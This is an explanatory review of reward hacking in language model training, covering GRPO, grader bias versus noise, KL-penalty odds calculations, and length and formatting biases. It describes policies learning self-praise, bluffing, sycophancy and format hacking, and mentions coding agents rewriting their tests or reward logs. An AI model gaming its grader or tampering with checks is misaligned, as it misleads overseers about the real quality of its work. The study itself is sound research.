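# How reinforcement learning policies find and exploit systematic biases in model graders

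## Model graders and the errors that count as biases

During reinforcement learning, a stage of language model training, the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The scores often come from a second model, the grader. Some of a grader's mistakes are systematic. For example, it may give long answers higher marks than equally good short ones, and a policy trained against it can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. An exploit is behaviour that raises the grader's score without raising true quality. Reward hacking occurs when exploits multiply during training while true quality stalls or falls.

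Developers use graders because they cannot easily measure what they want to reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe human preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and point out that truthfulness and safety are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Price also matters, because training requires a great many grades. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, priced the grading of answers to HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Per 1,000 tasks, a careful protocol with the frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $133, and a lighter protocol with the small open model Gemma 4 26B cost 45 cents. Grading a run with 96,000 answers would cost nearly $13,000 with the first protocol and about $43 with the second. The cheaper grader is often the practical choice, and its errors become part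 of the reward.

### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, a single number with no reasons attached. Developers train it on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and it learns to score answers so that the preferred one tends to get the higher score. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If people in the comparison data tended to favor an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the network can learn to reward those features as easily as it learns to reward accuracy.

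A judge needs no such training, because it is a general language model prompted to grade an answer. The prompt often includes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely diagnosis, 3 for advising when to seek urgent care and 2 for mentioning a side effect. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. The rubric makes the grade easier to inspect, but a model still has to decide whether the answer "advises when to seek urgent care", and it may accept vague advice.

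A verifier has a narrower job: it decides whether an answer matches a reference solution. Some verifiers are programs with fixed rules. These tend to be too strict, since a program that compares strings will reject "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". Language models cope better with such variants but bring errors of their own. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report one comparison on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones; the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. (The literature uses the words loosely, and many papers call a rubric judge a "verifier".)

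### One step of training

The most common training method in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods trained an additional model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that model and compares the policy's answers with one another.

In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers to it; Shao and colleagues used 64. The answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each answer, and the algorithm computes the group's mean score. It then adjusts the policy to make every word of an above-average answer a little more likely and every word of a below-average answer a little less likely. The adjustment is proportional to the answer's advantage, which is the distance of its score from the mean,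 measured in units of the group's spread. A penalty with weight β holds the policy near its starting point, and β sets how tightly. The cycle then repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

Under GRPO, a grader's errors matter only if they change the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. If a harsh grader takes 0.2 off every score, the group's mean also falls by 0.2 and the update stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and found that the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average. That is a serious fault for a student who needs a pass mark, but a uniform difference of that size would not affect training under GRPO.

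### Quality, bias and noise

A simple formula separates the parts of a grade:

score = true quality + bias + noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that planted known biases in a judge to watch policies find them. For example, a patient might ask about combining two drugs. If one answer warns of a dangerous interaction and another misses it, a difference in score for this reason reflects true quality. If a third answer is no better than the second but ends by declaring itself thorough and medically accurate, and the judge gives it a higher score, the increase is bias. If the same judge gives the same answer 0.7 on one run and 0.6 on the next, the difference is noise.

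Grader bias is a consistent shift in the score that comes from a feature unrelated to the quality being graded. In practice, nobody can see the three terms separately, because true quality is not directly observable and one answer can set off several biases at once. The terms also do not always simply add together, since a long answer may earn marks both for its length and for the extra facts it contains.

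The noise term is large, but noise of this size can nearly cancel out in an average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. It attributes 44.7% of the variance in the scores to the judges' own randomness and the rest to differences between questions. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with nothing changed. On average, 21.2% of the verdicts differed between runs, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so most of the changes cancelled out.

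The same arithmetic applies to training, which adds up many small updates. If the noise in one grade has a typical size of 0.5, the noise in the average of 10,000 independent grades is typically 0.5 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.005. A bias of 0.05 is too small to notice in any single grade, but it remains 0.05 in the average, ten times the size of the noise. Random errors push a given habit up about as often as down, while a bias pushes the same way each time the habit appears. More grading does not remove the bias. Sunkavalli found that repeated grades from one judge soon settled on a stable value without becoming as accurate as a second trained human marker.

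Tampering is a different problem from grader bias, which a policy can exploit through the text it submits, without special access. A coding agent that can access its own test files may rewrite the tests so that they always pass, or alter the log from which the reward is computed. Wang, Tian and colleagues class this as exploitation of the environment, separate from exploitation of the evaluator. The grader's judgment may be sound in these cases, because the policy has changed what the grader sees or replaced the grader altogether. The remedy is to lock down the files and tools, since knowing the grader's preferences would not prevent tampering.

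### How far the averaging argument goes

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained the open model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they selected each prompt with probability p and inverted all the test results for all its answers. At noise rates up to 20%, the trained model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score after clean training. At 30% it stayed within about two points, and at 40% it fell substantially.

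An inverted group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but intact groups push it back. If a fraction p < 1/2 of groups is inverted, the average push keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2p of its size. At 20% noise, 60% of the push remains.

The paper's title is broader than its experiment. The researchers redrew the noise each time a prompt came up, so no answer pattern could reliably earn extra reward from it, and they state that they did not establish robustness to persistent biases. The form of the random noise also mattered. When they inverted the grades of single answers instead of whole groups, at a rate of 10%, the best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.864. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, whose rewards kept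 rising while the real test results got worse. These were single runs, and they don't show which errors lowered the scores, but the model graders' errors look much less like noise that averages out.

Other work limits this argument further. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong at random. In another, which fixed the amount of training and penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Random errors take time to average out, and the penalty may keep the policy from ever fully catching up. Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the robustness claim outright in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, arguing that earlier "noisy" datasets still contained many correct labels. In their own experiments, the wrong labels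 came from a model's mistakes, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of such labels grew. The disagreement is partly about what counts as noise. A wrong reference answer is wrong every time the prompt is used, so its effect doesn't average out as independent random errors do. But it also doesn't give the policy a trick that works across prompts, so it lowers accuracy without creating an exploit.

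*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares random and systematic verifier errors. It calls an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer's text, and systematic if it does. On sums with decimal numbers, random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues also found that such a collapse can follow even when the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is very low at the start. The usual measure of a grader, its average error on a fixed set of answers, can therefore miss an error that later makes training collapse.

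### The gold check and its limits

To tell reward hacking from real improvement, researchers need a second measure of quality, the gold check, that the policy does not train on. For arithmetic it can be the correct answer, and for short programs it can be a run of the tests, which is one reason so many controlled experiments use these tasks. For medical advice or essays, it is usually another language model, larger and more expensive than the grader.

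Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues describe a hierarchy of graders. The top level is an oracle that is always right, which nobody can build. "Golden" graders, in their case three frontier models from different companies, approximate the oracle, and cheap graders at the lowest level supply the reward. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one golden grader's decisions and found no mistakes. That is reassuring, but the sample is small and could not rule out errors that the golden and cheap graders share.

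Combining models from different families helps less than one would hope because they share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine judges erred on the same items and calculated that together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models as their gold check, but they call it "a stronger reference, not ground truth" and do not rule out failures that the panel shares with the graders. The panel's preference also depended on whether it was given the rubric. The three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it.

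If the gold check shares a bias with the grader, the exploit raises both scores and looks like progress. Something like this may have happened in the experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues. Their reference score came from the same model as the biased score and was "unbiased" only in that it had no added bonus. A policy rewarded for praising its own answers scored much lower on a test of instruction-following than a policy trained without the bonus, 23.7 against 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, it scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the harm. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge favors the features the policy learned to produce, but they did not test this, and the gap is small.

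## How training turns a small bias into a habit

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" turned up 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. How far such a bias spreads depends on how common the favored feature is before training, how much extra score it earns, and how tightly training holds the policy to its starting point.

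### The odds calculation

The penalty that holds the policy near its starting point is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved: it is the average, over the policy's current answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. The policy that earns the most reward after subtracting this penalty has a simple form, stated by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

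new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for one prompt sum to 1. The formula comes from considering a small shift of probability from answer B to answer A. At the optimum, the reward gained must equal the extra penalty, because otherwise the shift or its reverse would be an improvement. The two are equal only if the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of exp((reward of A − reward of B)/β).

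Now take a feature, say a closing sentence of self-praise, that adds a fixed bonus to the score and has no other connection with the reward. Sort the answers by whether they contain it. Apart from the bonus, rewards in the two groups follow the same distribution, so the formula scales both groups by the same factor and then scales the self-praising group by a further exp(bonus/β). Everything the groups share cancels when one divides the first by the second:

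odds after training = odds before training × exp(bonus/β)

Suppose 2% of the starting policy's answers contain the feature, odds of 2 to 98, and the bonus for it is 0.5. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and the feature ends up in 13% of answers. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, about 148, and the share rises to 75%. Since only the ratio of bonus to β matters, a bonus of 0.05 also reaches 75% if β is 0.01.

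The calculation starts again with each training run, so the penalty limits only the change made within that run. If a developer starts a second run from the model at 13%, with the same bonus and β = 0.25, the feature rises to 53%, and a third run raises it to 89%. Something similar can happen when developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, because the next model then starts with a higher rate of the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

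The formula is an idealization. It treats each prompt separately, but a network shares its parameters across all prompts. For example, goblins became more frequent by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The formula also assumes that training runs until nothing more can improve. Many runs stop well before that, and many use no KL penalty, in which case the number of training steps determines how much a bias grows. Finally, the formula preserves the relative frequencies of answers with equal rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real networks often cannot match this distribution, and that when β is small they tend to collapse onto a few accepted outputs because repeating one answer is easy to learn.

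### Behaviours that travel with reward

Few features come with a fixed bonus and no other ties to the score. A more general result comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who study models that endorse a user's false belief. They write β for the strength of optimization, the inverse of the KL weight, so their exp(βr) is exp(r/β) in the notation used here. When optimization is weak, their result reads:

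change in a behaviour's rate ≈ covariance of behaviour and reward ÷ β

The covariance is measured over the starting policy's answers. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers that show it and answers that don't, where p is the starting rate. With a fixed bonus, that difference is the bonus. The feature at 2% with a bonus of 0.5 therefore has a covariance of 0.0098. With a very strong penalty, β = 5, the approximation and the exact formula both give a new rate of 2.2%. At β = 0.25, the approximation gives 5.9%, less than half the true figure. The approximation shows whether a behaviour will start to become more or less common, but badly underestimates how far its rate can move.

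A behaviour can covary with reward without causing it. If good answers happen to open with a certain phrase more often than bad ones do, the phrase will spread even if the grader would give the same score without it. The effect also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is largest when a behaviour appears in half the answers and close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never shows it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training can amplify sycophancy very little when a model is confident of a fact whatever the user believes.

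Under strong optimization, training can favor the behavior with the lower average reward. Suppose correcting a user always earns 0.5, while agreeing usually earns 0, but one agreeing answer in twenty is charming enough to earn 2. Agreeing earns less on average (0.1), and with β = 1 training reduces it. With β = 0.5 training increases it, because exp(reward/β) gives the few top-scoring answers much more weight. This is why the exact version of the covariance result uses exp(reward/β) instead of the reward.

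### Selection without training

A biased grader can amplify a habit without any training. In best-of-N selection, a fixed model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the grader's bonus for a feature is large enough to outweigh any difference in quality, an answer with that feature is selected whenever at least one of the N answers has it. A feature that appears in 2% of the model's answers then appears in 28% of selected answers with N = 16 and 73% with N = 64.

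Shapira and colleagues also prove a covariance result for best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. It changes the rate of a behaviour by N times the covariance between the behaviour and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. To test this, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-N to a separate model, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

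Best-of-N selection can make any answer at most N times as frequent, so a feature found in one answer in a million stays rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it samples each new batch of answers from the policy it has just updated.

### What one accepted answer is worth

GRPO gets there in small steps, and the size of the push on an answer depends on the rest of its group. Take a group of eight answers that a grader accepts (reward 1) or rejects (reward 0), and let q be the share it accepts. The mean reward is q, so an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it. The spread, computed as the usual sample standard deviation, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives the advantage:

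advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the grader accepts one answer in eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts five of the eight, each has an advantage of 0.72. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, for large groups, an accepted answer's advantage approaches √((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of answers accepted.

An exploit that fools the grader is therefore worth over three times as much on the harder prompt. On an easy prompt, many correct answers earn the same reward, whereas on a prompt the policy usually fails, the exploit may be the only answer that passes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this with exploitable judges. Early in training, those judges accepted 19–23% of answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7–2.0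 and 0.7–0.8 respectively. In their experiments, exploits took hold only on the hard problems.

Task difficulty can also determine whether training reinforces an exploit, since a pattern becomes more common on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If a meaningless string passes 30% of the time, training reinforces it on hard tasks where 20% of other answers pass, but suppresses it on easier tasks where 65% pass.

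The extreme case is a prompt that the policy almost never solves. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight answers fail in about two groups out of three, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. If the grader accepts an exploit in one of them, the policy does learn from that group, but it learns only the exploit. Uniform groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong, based on recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems.

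In Bay and Yearick's analysis, the total update from a prompt is proportional to the group's spread, which is largest when half the answers pass. A hard prompt therefore concentrates the upward push on one answer but does not move the policy more overall. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the spread, reduces this imbalance without removing it. The advantages in the example become 0.875 and 0.375, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.4.

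Because GRPO divides by the spread of the grades, the spread also enters the odds calculation. Mroueh shows that if each round of training runs to its optimum, the odds of an accepted answer are the starting policy's odds times exp(1/(β × spread)), where β is the KL weight and the spread comes from the previous round. The spread is 0.5 when half the answers pass and 0.3 when a tenth do, so dividing by it works like lowering the KL weight on prompts where most answers get the same grade.

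GRPO gives correct answers large advantages on hard prompts, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that these are underestimates relative to the policy's true success rate. If that rate is 5%, for example, a group of eight answers affects training only when at least one is correct, so the success rate measured in that group is at least 12.5%.

### When quality starts to fall

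Nothing so far implies that training makes answers worse. If a feature is harmless and unrelated to quality, it can spread while quality improves. The trouble starts when an exploit takes the place of good work. Consider a toy policy with two independent habits. Checking its facts, which it does in half its answers, adds 0.5 to both the score and true quality. Bluffing, which it does in 2%, adds 0.5 to the score but takes 0.5 off quality. The odds calculation gives these averages:

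| KL weight β | Answers with checking | Answers with bluffing | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 5% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while quality rises and then collapses. Checking and bluffing earn the same reward. But checking is common at the start, so it grows first and soon reaches its limit, and bluffing takes over later.

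Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this shape in real models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to measure true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters each. They optimized policies against the graders by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N. As optimization continued, the graders' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

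The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to each grader. Gao and colleagues found the first formula with N up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction at N = 60,000. Larger graders and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also point out that independent random error in a grader cannot explain the fall in gold score. Under the simplest assumptions, such error makes the grader's score overstate the gain, but quality still rises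 with that score.

Later work describes the role of data more precisely. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40% when K is not the limit. Letting K exceed log M brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the grader. The dependence on M fitted their data well, both for best-of-N and for reweighting sampled answers by exp(reward/β), but they did not train any policies.

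Whether a KL penalty protects quality depends on the kind of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are very rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can get an enormous average reward by occasionally producing a wildly overrated answer, which adds almost nothing to the KL divergence and leaves quality unchanged. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but the guarantee also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate. The bluffing policy's errors violate it too, and its quality falls to zero even though those errors are never larger than 1.

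Training does not always improve the policy at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features raised that reward from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with judges that marked school mathematics without seeing the correct answers. Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 0.04, although the judges accepted more and more answers wherever Wang tracked acceptance. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 0.054 but brought no clear gain for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, so the judges may not be the reason the smaller policy failed to improve.

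Biases in the judge seem to have caused the smaller policy's decline in accuracy. Against a 1-billion-parameter judge, its acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% and its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge from another family, its acceptance rate rose only from 47% to 58%, and its accuracy stayed at 33%.

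## Length, formatting and stock phrases

A rising acceptance rate shows that a policy has learned to produce something its grader rewards, but not what that is. Length, formatting and stock phrases are good features to check because they are easy to count. Researchers can give a grader two versions of an answer that differ in one feature and compare the scores, or they can count how often the feature appears in a policy's answers before and after training. The results can differ, because a grader may reward a feature that the policy rarely produces, and a feature can become more common for reasons unrelated to the grader.

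### Do graders prefer longer answers?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. To isolate length, they then told GPT-4o to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and to rewrite the longer version to make it short again. The two rewrites form the test pair, because other traces of rewriting could have influenced a comparison between the long version and the original answer.

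Four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, whereas majority votes of three people favored it in only 33.7%. This gap is better evidence of bias than the 60.1% alone, because an unbiased grader would not necessarily choose each version half the time.

Judges differ in how strongly they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added only filler, so the right verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 is a difference of only six verdicts, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may be neutral.

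Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a different conclusion about the same five models and 16 others. They used MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that human experts have compared, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Since the models are the same, the disagreement must come from the tests. Answers in MT-Bench differ in correctness, detail and much else, which can hide a moderate preference for length. A judge that valued useful detail should also show some positive correlation, so values this close to zero may mean the measure is insensitive. Soumik's pairs are probably the better guide to training, because when the answers in a GRPO group are similar in quality, a small preference for length can determine which ones training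 reinforces.

### Do answers grow during training?

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that the reward gains from training on human feedback came largely from longer answers, and they traced this to the reward models, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code.

A recent comparison comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, changing only the grader. One grader was GPT-5, which marked each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference. Three were trained reward models. RLAR, their own method, uses an agent to choose a grader for each question, often a program that checks the answer. A further set of graders, chosen by hand, also relied on such checks where possible. The KL weight was only 0.0001, and there was no penalty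 for length. These are the average lengths of the answers, probably in tokens:

| Grader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| Skywork reward model (Llama) | 147 | 845 |
| Skywork reward model (Qwen) | 134 | 1,192 |
| Seed-X reward model | 90 | 1,136 |
| graders chosen by hand | 77 | 693 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |

Feng and colleagues report that models trained with the GPT-5 judge gave answers 30% longer than models trained with RLAR, which partly uses rule-based rewards. Their averages imply a larger difference, of 43% and 48% for the two models. Compared with the same models before training, the answers were 33% and 37% longer. The three reward models did not consistently lengthen answers. All three made Llama's answers shorter, and they changed the length of Qwen's by between -21% and +12%. Bharadwaj and colleagues had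 found that reward models trained on earlier Skywork data preferred longer answers. Feng and colleagues did not test the newer reward models for this preference, but the contrast suggests that a length preference measured on fixed pairs may not predict whether answers grow longer during training.

Some of the growth in answer length during training doesn't come from grader bias. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found that GRPO itself lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. In its original form, GRPO averages each answer's update over the words in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each word's share of the update is −0.01 in a 100-word answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-word answer. Long wrong answers therefore lose less probability per word than short ones.

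A rubric can also reward length even when the judge is unbiased. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every criterion had a positive weight, so an extra claim might satisfy another criterion and lost no points if it was irrelevant. Even a perfectly accurate judge would therefore have rewarded a policy for covering everything the rubric might mention. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training, and the gains in score were concentrated in criteria that check whether an answer includes some piece of content.

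Such shared causes may explain what Plesner and colleagues saw in their study of cheap verifiers. On PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions, legal answers grew from about 1,900 tokens and financial answers from about 2,400, both to about 4,900, with every grader they tried. The limit was 5,000 tokens, and by the end of training between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off there. All the runs used the same reward and length set-up and had no effective KL penalty, so the growth cannot be attributed to one grader's bias. Plesner and colleagues also say they cannot tell useful elaboration from padding in these runs.

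### Separating useful detail from padding

Long answers are often better because they can include a caveat, a worked step or a second option that the reader needs, and a grader that rewards them for this is grading correctly. This makes a bias toward length hard to identify. In the RLAR experiments, training with the GPT-5 judge raised Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32% to 92%, as measured by exact match with the correct answer. Its answers also became longer. But the policy trained with RLAR scored 94% with answers that were a third shorter on average across all tasks, so the extra length was probably unnecessary on GSM8K. In conversation, the policy trained with the GPT-5 judge scored highest, but GPT-5 was also the evaluator, so any bias toward length would have raised both the training reward and the evaluation score.

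One way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. If the trained policy still wins, length alone cannot explain its advantage. This works while the two policies' answers overlap in length, but when typical answers have more than doubled, few pairs remain, and they may come from unusually simple prompts. Matching also fails to capture one harm of longer answers, that readers must read twice as much text to find the same facts.

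Length-controlled win rates keep all the pairs and correct for length afterwards. Dubois and colleagues introduced them in 2024, as Soumik notes. In simplified form, the method fits this equation to a judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the new model wins = quality gap + c × length gap

The constant c is estimated from how verdicts vary with the length gap across prompts. Setting the length gap to zero then gives the win rate expected if the answers were equally long. If a new model wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.41, and the estimated length term accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

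The correction is reliable only to the extent that length and quality are separate. If answers are longer because they contain more relevant facts, the correction removes some of the value of those facts along with the effect of length. If a policy pads its answers mainly on prompts it handles badly, the equation underestimates the judge's preference for length, and the correction is too small. If the new model's answers are always far longer, the estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation. Correcting for length also does not remove a preference for lists or a confident tone.

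A third approach is to edit the answers to control what the extra text contains. Besides the padded pairs, Soumik made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88–100% of cases, so even those without a preference for padding noticed missing content. Truncation is an easy test, though, because the text breaks off. It is also hard to pad an answer without adding information. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence about exercise adds that the activity should last at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would count as useful information.

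Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that answers can get worse as they get longer during training. The panel that preferred the untrained model's answers when it had no rubric also rated the trained policy's answers lower for conciseness, relevance and factual correctness. Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances to be wrong, but the experiment did not vary length independently, so this is only a correlation.

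### Formatting

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested structure the same way as length, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they used lists or similar formatting. Reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. On this evidence, the preference mostly reflects what readers want, even though it looks like a much stronger bias than the one for length.

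The preference for structured answers also has a visible source in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 human comparisons from the data behind the reward models, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The reward models' higher rate of 89.5% does not necessarily mean that they exaggerated the preference, because the answers in the training data also differed in content, which often outweighed formatting. When everything else is equal, even a tiny bonus for lists is enough to win every comparison. The percentage therefore shows how consistently graders favour structure, but not the size of the bonus, which is needed for the odds calculation.

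The reward models' preference for long answers must come from something other than the data. In the same sample, people's choices were related to length in much the same way as on the rewritten pairs, where they mostly preferred the shorter version.

Soumik's results are less favourable to formatting. When the same content was presented in Markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) and in plain prose, the bias towards Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73–97% of the time. The human sample is very small, and the kind of formatting may matter, since a numbered list can help a reader more than bold type does. Whether judges overvalue formatting probably depends on the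 question and the reader.

The clearest case in training concerns the format of final answers. The prompts in Feng and colleagues' experiments required four hash signs before the answer to a GSM8K problem and a box around the answer to a Hendrycks-MATH problem. After training against any of the three reward models, Qwen3-8B put its answers in boxes on both sets. Its GSM8K score fell from 32% to zero because the program that checked the answers searched for the hash signs. The model had not lost its ability to do arithmetic, since its Hendrycks-MATH score rose from 20% to between 36% and 73%.

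Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, but they did not test whether the reward models scored boxed answers higher. The reward models may have given the same score whether or not an answer followed the instruction. A habit learned on one set of problems could then spread to the other, as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, because the reward would not penalize it. That would not be an exploit in the strict sense, although the user would still get an answer in the wrong format. The policy trained with the GPT-5 judge did not have this problem.

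### Stock phrases

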